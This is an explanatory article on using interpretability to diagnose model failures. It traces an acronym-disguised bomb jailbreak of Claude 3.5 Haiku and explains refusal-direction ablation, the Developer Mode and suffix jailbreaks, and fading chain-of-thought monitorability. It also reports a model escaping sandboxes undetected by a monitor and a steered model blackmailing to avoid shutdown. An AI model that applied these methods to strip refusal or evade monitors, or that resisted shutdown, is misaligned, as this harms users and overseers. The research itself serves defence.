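# Using mechanistic interpretability to diagnose AI model failures and correct training

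## From a bad output to its internal cause

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, aimed to explain those computations completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift over the past year towards work that developers can use sooner, including finding out why a model misbehaved. When a language model gives dangerous instructions or deceives a user, for example, investigators search its internal activity for the cause. Developers then use the findings to decide what to change, often in the model's training.

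Suppose a chatbot answers a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The transcript fits several explanations. The disguise may have kept the model from detecting the danger. Or the model may have detected it and answered anyway, because something in the prompt kept that detection from leading to a refusal. Training may also have created a habit of complying by rewarding answers that pleased whoever was asking. Training on more disguised requests would help if the model missed the danger. It would help much less if the model detected the danger, because the problem would then be the link from detection to refusal. If the reward created the habit, new examples would leave that reward in place, and the next training run may well bring the habit back.

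*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which proposes writing up model failures the way doctors write up cases, makes the same argument about false statements. One model may state falsehoods because its training data contained errors, another because its instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. Jeong also discusses the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after the model began to flatter its users. Commentators called the problem sycophancy, an alignment failure, over-optimization or reward hacking (getting a high training score by a route the designers did not intend). Those labels suggest different repairs, and the flattery was consistent with every label.

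### What transcripts leave out

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The obvious way to learn why a model did something is to read this reasoning, which works to the extent that the text reflects the computation that produced the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tracks how far this holds, using the term monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

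According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model in the tests reached problems of about 6 minutes. Reasoning that would take a student up to 40 minutes may therefore leave no text for an investigator to read. When the researchers told models to keep certain content out of their written reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because those tests used explicit instructions, they do not establish how often models leave things out unprompted.

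Records of actions have gaps too. UK AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. In a separate pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, which makes transcripts of good behavior harder to interpret.

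OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to ordinary model development. It found that models which predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that later training can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described the lack of such control as reassuring. Written reasoning can also mislead even when it hides nothing. UK AISI (2026), investigating an attack by the earlier Claude Mythos 5, noted that a model's invalid justifications can make misconduct harder for a monitor to catch.

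UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. But explaining a bad action is harder than catching it, because different causes can produce the same text. Investigators need to examine the model's internal computation to tell those causes apart.

### The numbers inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list then passes through a stack of processing stages called layers. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, simplified a little, each layer makes two additions to the list *x* at token position *i*:

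$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from the current and earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at that position. Each layer adds to the token's list of numbers instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

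Activations change with every prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only when someone trains or edits the model. An investigator who alters an activation to repair a failure therefore changes only that run, but altering the weights changes every later run. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

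An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that models represent concepts as directions in this space. Moving the point along one direction would strengthen the concept "this request is harmful", and moving it along another would strengthen "this text is in French". This assumption has held up well enough to be useful, but it is still a hypothesis, and the methods that follow can miss anything a model stores in another form.

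### Finding a direction and removing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Here *μ* with a subscript is the mean activation on one set, *d* is the difference of means, and *r* is *d* scaled to length one. For example, in an invented model whose activations have two numbers, two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). Then *d* is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r* is (0.6, 0.8).

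Multiplying the matching entries of *x* and *r* and adding the products gives *x*·*r*, which measures how far the activation *x* extends along *r*. The harmful prompts score 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones score 1.4 and 2.6. A cut-off of 4.5 separates the two groups, so the direction and cut-off together form a crude probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. More often, researchers find the direction by training a probe on labelled examples.

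Steering means adding a direction to an activation, or subtracting it, and watching what the model does. Adding *d* to the harmless activation (1, 1) gives (4, 5), which scores 6.4, well inside the harmful range. Ablation removes the direction altogether:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\, r$$

Suppose a new prompt produces the activation *x* = (6, 3). Its score is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6, so ablation subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). This leaves only the part of the activation at right angles to *r*, (2.4, −1.8), whose score is 2.4 × 0.6 − 1.8 × 0.8 = 0.

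Arditi and colleagues did this with real chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then used separate prompts to choose the candidate that worked best. They steered at a single layer but ablated at every layer and position, so that later layers couldn't add the direction back. Across 13 openly available models, ablation made the models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and steering made them refuse harmless ones. When steered, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

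The meaning of such a direction depends on the two sets of prompts being contrasted. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same subtraction on prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. The two contrasts are almost the same in a model that refuses nearly everything harmful, but the directions for harmfulness and refusal can still differ inside the network. *HARC* (2026) separates these directions and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, they diverge most in the late layers. This distinction matters for the chatbot with the bomb-making request because the harmfulness direction bears on whether the model represented the request as harmful, and the refusal direction on whether it was going to refuse.

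Ablation can set an activation to a value the model doesn't normally produce. In the two-number example, the harmless prompts scored about 2 on average, but ablation set the score to 0, a value none of them had. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that an edited activation may no longer represent anything meaningful, and reports one model that produced nonsense as a result. If a model stops refusing because it can no longer form sentences, the result is not evidence about how refusal works.

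A difference of means also requires the investigator to guess the relevant concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids the guess. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F$$

Each *d* is a feature's direction, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the original activation and penalises it for using many features at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Some features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, others to security flaws in code or to deception.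 The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was left unexplained, and the cause of a failure could be in that part. The researchers also cautioned against inferring much from the existence of a feature for lying, because a model can represent the concept without producing lies.

### Why a readable signal need not be a cause

That caution applies to every method that reads activations. In an invented model, each activation has three numbers, and a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the first is above 2. Every harmful prompt gives (4, 4, 1) and every harmless one gives (0, 0, 1). The second number tracks harm as well as the first, perhaps because it records violent vocabulary, but no later layer uses it to decide on a refusal. A probe that reads only the second number classifies every prompt correctly. Yet ablating the direction (0, 1, 0)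 turns (4, 4, 1) into (4, 0, 1), and the model still refuses. Ablating (1, 0, 0) instead gives (0, 4, 1), and the model complies even though the probe still classifies the prompt as harmful. Ablating the difference of means, (4, 4, 0), also stops the refusal, but doesn't show which of the two numbers caused it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes a real pair of this kind. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both fired on the word "green" and looked much alike by the usual descriptions. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was instead a cause of a different behaviour. It fed into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use, and when the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing it changed the answer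 to the code for blue.

The same researchers tested several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Without steering, the model generally recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Steering with one feature led it to blackmail. Steering with the others had no effect, and they connected to features about merely discussing desperation. An auditor who had picked a feature by its description could easily have monitored the wrong one. In a small trial with ten groups of look-alike features, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to rank the features by their effect on the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random order averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most. With information about each feature's other effects, including what it fed into, the score improved to 0.355,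 which is still poor.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Ablating these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers repeated the test with different samples, the figures were 10.5% for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features, so the finding that shared features have more effect looks more reliable than the size of the difference.

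Ablating their causal features did not make the model honest, either. In a sample of 800 statements, ablation changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", and accuracy did not rise. The features controlled which word the model produced, but without the accuracy check, a reader might have concluded that they controlled whether the model lied.

A probe may score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control, which is to give words random labels and see whether the probe learns those just as well. If it doesn't, the probe has found something about the concept, but only an intervention can help show whether the model uses it. Steering can show that adding a direction is enough to cause a behaviour. An investigator of a past failure usually wants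 to know whether the model was depending on the direction in that case, and it was if ablating the direction stops the behaviour.

### The steps of an investigation

An investigation starts by reproducing the failure, ideally alongside a matched case in which the model behaves well. One example is the work on "harm pressure" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The researchers wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Either guessing or deliberately answering about half the questions wrong would produce that figure.

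The next step is to identify competing candidate causes. The team asked whether the model had come to represent the wrong answer as correct, and whether the parts that normally pick out an answer still worked. The evidence pointed to a problem with attention. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and together they reduced the relevant components' attention to the correct answer. In other investigations, researchers look for candidates with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt, or with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text.

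Investigators then intervene on the suspected cause. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, which is strong evidence that much of the failure depended on it. When the failure is a long chain of actions, investigators can also resample by editing the transcript at some point, running the model again from there, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

An intervention that proves what caused a failure may still be a bad way to fix it. Here, steering against refusal would make the model give correct answers to people who have just stated a harmful purpose. A developer would more likely want the model to decline openly, and could add that to its instructions. Developers can also block a known attack or run a probe as an alarm. They can make an ablation permanent without further training by writing it into the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did to disable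 refusal. These measures are quick to deploy, but they don't change whatever in the training caused the problem.

Changing the training is slower and requires a correct diagnosis. If the model failed to detect a kind of harm, developers can add examples of it. If the model detected the harm but continued anyway, they can directly train the connection between detecting harm and refusing. If the model learned the behaviour from a reward, they have to change the reward.

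The last step is to retest the model on cases that were not used in the diagnosis or the retraining. A model can learn to refuse the exact wording of one jailbreak and still comply with similar ones. Investigators should also check for new faults, such as refusals of harmless requests, and repeat the internal measurements as well as the behavioural ones. If a probe no longer detects the cause after retraining, the cause may be gone, or the model may now represent it along a direction the probe does not read.

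## A jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a real jailbreak similar to the disguised bomb request described above. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, a phrase of harmless words whose initials spelled "bomb". They told it to put the initials together, explain how to make what they spelled, and answer immediately without thinking step by step. Haiku wrote the word, named some ingredients in a single sentence, and only then said that it could not give detailed instructions. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word.

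### Building an attribution graph

To find out why the refusal came late, the researchers used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a computation instead of rewriting an activation. It reads the residual stream and learns to predict what the MLPs will add to it, using features that are easier to interpret than the MLPs' own neurons. Each feature reads at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The prediction for layer *ℓ* is

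$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where *a* with superscript *k* lists how active the features at layer *k* are, and *W* holds what each of them contributes at layer *ℓ*. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, corrections for whatever the features failed to predict. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token position draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another reduces to a multiplication:

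$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here *a* is the activity of a source feature *s*, *w* is the strength of its connection to a target feature *t*, and *h* is the target's total input. The target becomes active only if *h* passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "make a bomb" feature has a threshold of 2. A "bomb" feature supplies 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and a "how-to request" feature supplies 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Together they supply 2.2, which is enough to activate the target, but neither is enough alone.

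Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections. Pruning keeps those that matter most to the output, typically reducing the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by meaning and label the groups by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it provides only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, the researchers strengthened or suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself and checked whether its output changed as expected from the graph. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring these effects.

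### Why Haiku wrote the word

In the graph for the direct question, "bomb" features combined with the word "make" to activate "making a bomb" features. These activated features for dangerous requests and then refusal features, which made Haiku more likely to output "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

The graph for the jailbreak had no such chain before the first word of the reply. Features for each word in the phrase combined with features for taking initials, and each combination promoted its own letter or letters of the output. The letters came together only in the output, so at this stage Haiku had no internal representation of the whole word that could trigger a refusal. Its spelling mistakes fit this account, as it nearly always got the first three letters right but had roughly a 10% chance of producing a misspelling such as "BOMBO".

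The disguise had kept Haiku from detecting the danger, but that explains only why it wrote the first word, "BOMB". That word was then in its context like any other, and Haiku still continued with "To make a bomb".

### Why it kept going

The graphs for those next few words showed mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. An attribution graph includes only active features, so these graphs could not show why refusal was missing. The researchers had to search for the missing features by comparing the jailbreak with the direct question. Two plausible harm-related features responded to the word once it was written, but at only about 30% and 10% of their peak activity on the direct question.

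This suggested that Haiku represented "bomb" and "the user wants instructions" without combining them into "the user wants instructions for making a bomb". The request for instructions was in the user's prompt, while "bomb" was in Haiku's own reply, and attention had apparently failed to connect them.

The researchers tested this by activating a "make a bomb" feature on the word Haiku had written, at ten times the level it reached later in the reply. This activated features for harmful requests and could make Haiku refuse immediately. When they instead steered with features that respond to "bomb" in general, refusal did not become the most likely next step at any strength, though its probability rose from negligible to 6%. The contrast supports the idea that Haiku lacked the combined concept. Because the feature was activated so strongly, the test does not establish that it would have stopped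 the reply at its normal level.

Haiku supplied the missing concept by writing "To make a bomb". Two "making a bomb" features then became about 80% as active as they were on the direct question, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. One word later, Haiku stopped complying in about 30% of completions. After it named the first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until the end of the clause or sentence. The researchers established this by checking the plausible alternatives at each position by hand.

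At the start of its reply, Haiku failed to represent the request as harmful. A few words later it did represent the harm, but its tendency to finish a coherent sentence was stronger than its tendency to refuse. If training fixed only the first failure, any other attack that got the model to start answering could still exploit the second.

### Why it stopped at the full stop

Haiku's eventual refusal began with the word "However". In the graph, features for harmful requests and "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops among other things, together promoted that word. Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and instead promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I".

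When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features with attention patterns frozen, Haiku mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change in response, Haiku kept complying. The sentence boundary therefore seems to matter mainly through its effect on attention. The graph leaves out that effect, so the researchers could identify a cause of the refusal but could not fully trace how it worked.

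The finding also led to a prediction that anyone could test by prompting the model. If sentence boundaries give Haiku a chance to refuse, removing them should delay the refusal. Asking for a reply without punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, and in the published example Haiku never refused. This is good evidence for the role of sentence boundaries because it doesn't depend on the transcoder or on artificially strong steering.

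### A similar prompt with a different cause

A follow-up by Anthropic in April 2025 shows that one trace may not generalise far. When the researchers spelled out "bomb" as separate capital letters instead of hiding it in a phrase, Haiku refused. The graph for this prompt contained no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence, although the researchers had expected the prompt to fall somewhere between the direct question and the successful jailbreak.

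If "make" hardly mattered, Haiku should give the same refusal with a harmless verb, and it did. Asked how to *detect* a bomb, with "bomb" spelled out, it refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to create one. It answered the same question when "bomb" appeared normally or was hidden in the phrase.

The pressure towards coherence now favoured refusal. After "I do not provide", a coherent sentence had to name something forbidden, and Haiku continued with "creating explosives". When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, it continued with "bomb detection" instead, the subject the user had raised. The researchers could not identify what had triggered the refusal, because most of the inputs to the early harm features were error nodes. They speculated that spelled-out letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence of this.

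### What the graphs can miss

This method works less well on disguised prompts, because transcoders are trained on ordinary text and do worse on unusual text, which jailbreaks often rely on. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled letters to request malicious code. Nearly every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

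A transcoder can also predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small artificial network whose workings were known, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The usual training penalty for having many active features encouraged this. This matters for the Haiku trace, which includes the claim that the model produced the letters in parallel, without an intermediate step that joined them. A transcoder that flattens chains could show the same thing even if the step existed, so the misspellings are valuable as separate evidence.

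Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Each graph explains one output token on one prompt. The jailbreak itself was also sensitive to wording, since replacing one word of the phrase with another that had the same initial made Haiku much more likely to refuse soon after it began answering.

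Reading the graphs was also slow, taking a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Automation has since made it faster. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, built a system that groups and describes features without human help, and used it to find groups that controlled a harmful-advice jailbreak in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping and found the results as interpretable as human work. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model pick out those worth a person's attention. Faster reading makes it practical to trace many more jailbreaks, but it doesn't fix error nodes or unfaithful transcoders.

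### Comparing clean and attacked prompts

With many graphs, researchers could look for changes that successful attacks have in common. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried this on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model. They paired 30 attack prompts with harmless ones and compared the graphs. One of their measures, path rerouting, takes the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and averages how much each changes under attack:

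$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\ \text{attacked}) - A(p;\ \text{clean})|}{A(p;\ \text{clean}) + \epsilon}$$

*A* is the product of the connection strengths along path *p*, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rerouting correlated with attack success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), while counts of suppressed and newly active features did not.

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so the correlation rests on very few cases. All four were among the 11 attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Within that group, a rerouting threshold of 0.8 separated every success from every failure, but the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. They then ran 500 more pairs with unrelated topics. Rerouting was exactly zero for every pair because the paired graphs shared no paths to compare.

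The causal test also failed. For each of the four successful attacks, the researchers removed the three features that had emerged most strongly, but refusal did not return in any of them. They conclude that the attacks work through many features at once. That is possible, but they may have removed the wrong features, because they chose them by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output. Their abstract mentions several models and improved robustness, but the experiments include neither.

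Wagle and colleagues also argue that jailbreaks bypass safety features instead of suppressing them. Their comparison is poorly suited to showing this because its baseline is a harmless request for a cake recipe. Refusal features are unlikely to be very active on such a request, so an attack would have little to suppress. The Haiku study used the harmful question asked directly as its baseline, so it could find harm features that should have been active but were not.

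### From the diagnosis to a repair

The Haiku trace points to two changes in training. One is to teach the model to recognise a harmful request when part of it appears only in the model's own reply. In Haiku, features for specific dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, and transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that a model learns about many kinds of harm while learning to predict text, and that fine-tuning then connects this knowledge to refusal. Training on examples that split a request between prompt and reply could extend that connection to cases like this one. The examples would need to include harmless requests disguised in the same way, or the model might produce more refusals like the one about bomb detection.

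Even if Haiku had recognized the harmful request earlier, it might not have refused cleanly. In Anthropic's "harm pressure" experiments, described earlier, Haiku detected harmful intent but often answered wrongly instead of declining. A feature marking the correct answer was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so Haiku usually still represented the correct answer. Before fine-tuning, the model answered every question correctly, so the problem appeared during later training. The researchers did not establish which training examples were responsible, or whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

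The other change is to train the model to stop partway through an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes finding, for each harmful prompt, the point in a reply where the model is most likely to continue harmfully, then training it to return to a refusal from there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reactivates refusal without training by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. This apparently works because the model's assessment of harm is much easier to read at that marker than in the text it is generating. Similarly, Haiku was able to refuse once a full stop broke up the text.

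Neither method was developed from the Haiku trace, and Lindsey and colleagues report no retraining based on it. Their interventions tested the explanation of the jailbreak, but no one has tested whether training based on that explanation would have prevented it.

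## Why jailbreaks suppress refusal, and how to protect it

Tracing the Haiku jailbreak took a separate graph for each word of the reply. It is quicker to compare many attacks by measuring how far each one moves a model's activations along the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in 2024.

Ablating this direction made the 13 chat models tested, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, comply with harmful requests. Because a reply can avoid the word "sorry" without being harmful, the researchers also used a separate safety classifier to check the answers. Ablation hardly affected general ability. Llama-3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 79.9 to 79.8. However, scores on a test of common misconceptions fell slightly.

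Ablating the direction suppressed refusal more reliably in some models than in others. With the ablation written into its weights, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6% when it had its default one. Qwen 7B showed no such gap. Llama 2 apparently had another route to refusal, which the system prompt could still trigger.

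Arditi and colleagues also examined one jailbreak, a string of nonsense text that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests when added to the end of them. They ran 128 such requests with this suffix, with a random suffix of the same length, and with no suffix. Activity along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffix, but the jailbreak reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The drop appeared to come from changes in the attention heads, the separate units that perform attention within each layer. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the harmful request, but with the jailbreak they attended to the suffix.

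This result comes from one suffix on one small model. The researchers also left open what the refusal direction represents. They named it for its effect, but it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing two positions in the prompt. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction, and deleting them made models much less likely to refuse. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request.

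The researchers therefore recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last formatting token. They focused on the model's mistakes: harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last instruction token, activations for harmful requests the model answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last formatting token, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The first position thus reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model was about to refuse. Taking a difference of means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, respectively. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

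Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. The researchers instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

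These results show that the two directions have different effects, but they leave some doubt about what the refusal direction does. "No" is a word of refusal, so the direction may only promote such words, whatever the model has computed about harm. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that it may trigger refusal words without producing a decision to decline.

Other evidence supports a separate harmfulness signal. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples in each of 12 small models. The directions separated the two kinds of request with an average score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these models had had their refusal direction removed, and they could still represent a request as harmful after losing the ability to refuse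 it.

### Different attacks suppress different signals

A jailbreak could therefore work by hiding the harm from the model or by blocking the refusal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) favoured the first explanation. In most of the models it examined, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction, although the effect was much weaker in MPT 7B than in Vicuna 13B. Zhao and colleagues, however, found jailbreaks that left the harmfulness signal high and lowered only the refusal signal.

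Both can be right, because attacks differ. *HARC* measured three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B. Telling the model to play a character without rules lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request to look innocent lowered the harmfulness signal, while the refusal direction stayed active. Hiding the request in code lowered both, and these prompts looked much like harmless ones.

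The model answered the reworded requests even though its refusal direction was active, which the single-direction account does not easily explain. This result also conflicts with the same paper's broader claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The researchers measured these signals but did not intervene on them, so the pattern does not establish why each attack worked.

They then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Both signals were now strong for the role-play and reworded prompts but remained weaker for the code prompts. In the role-play and reworded cases, the harm became detectable once the model began writing it, as with Haiku after it wrote "To make a bomb".

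Refusal also has more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 groups, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more harmful requests meant refusing more harmless ones too. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this was because the groups shared a core of refusal features, while further features affected the style of each refusal. A single direction can therefore control refusal without being the whole mechanism, and ablating it leaves other components in place.

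### The smallest change that restores refusal

If attacks work in different ways, an average over many of them may not explain any particular one. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method for explaining a single jailbreak. It starts with a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that the model answered. It then looks for the fewest changes to the model's activations on the jailbreak that bring the refusal back.

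The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first pairs their tokens, repeating or skipping tokens of the original request as needed. It then considers changing one token's activation along one direction, *v*, from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary:

$$x' = x_{\text{jail}} + \big((x_{\text{orig}} - x_{\text{jail}}) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

This patch sets the jailbreak activation's component along *v* to the original request's value and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In a hypothetical example where the jailbreak's activation is (1, 4), the original's is (5, 2), and *v* is (1, 0), the patched activation is (5, 4).

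There are far too many pairs of token and direction to test each one, so LOCA estimates their effects:

$$s = (g \cdot v)\,\big((x_{\text{orig}} - x_{\text{jail}}) \cdot v\big)$$

Here *g* is the rate at which the gap between the model's predictions for the first word of its reply to the two prompts changes as the activation changes slightly. If *g*·*v* is −0.3 in the example, the estimate is −0.3 × 4 = −1.2, so the patch should shrink the gap by 1.2. LOCA applies the patch with the lowest estimate, then recalculates everything, because one patch can change the effect of the next. It repeats this up to 20 times.

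In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight patches in the early layers were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, usually failed even after 20 patches. Ordinary steering would change every token in the prompt, often 50 to 200.

One of the jailbreaks told Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to obtain firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak suppressed the first feature and made the request resemble a programming task. At layer 3, restoring refusal took five patches, and the results were much harder to interpret. Two patches weakened a feature for text about chemical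 companies. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. The researchers think they probably misread that feature.

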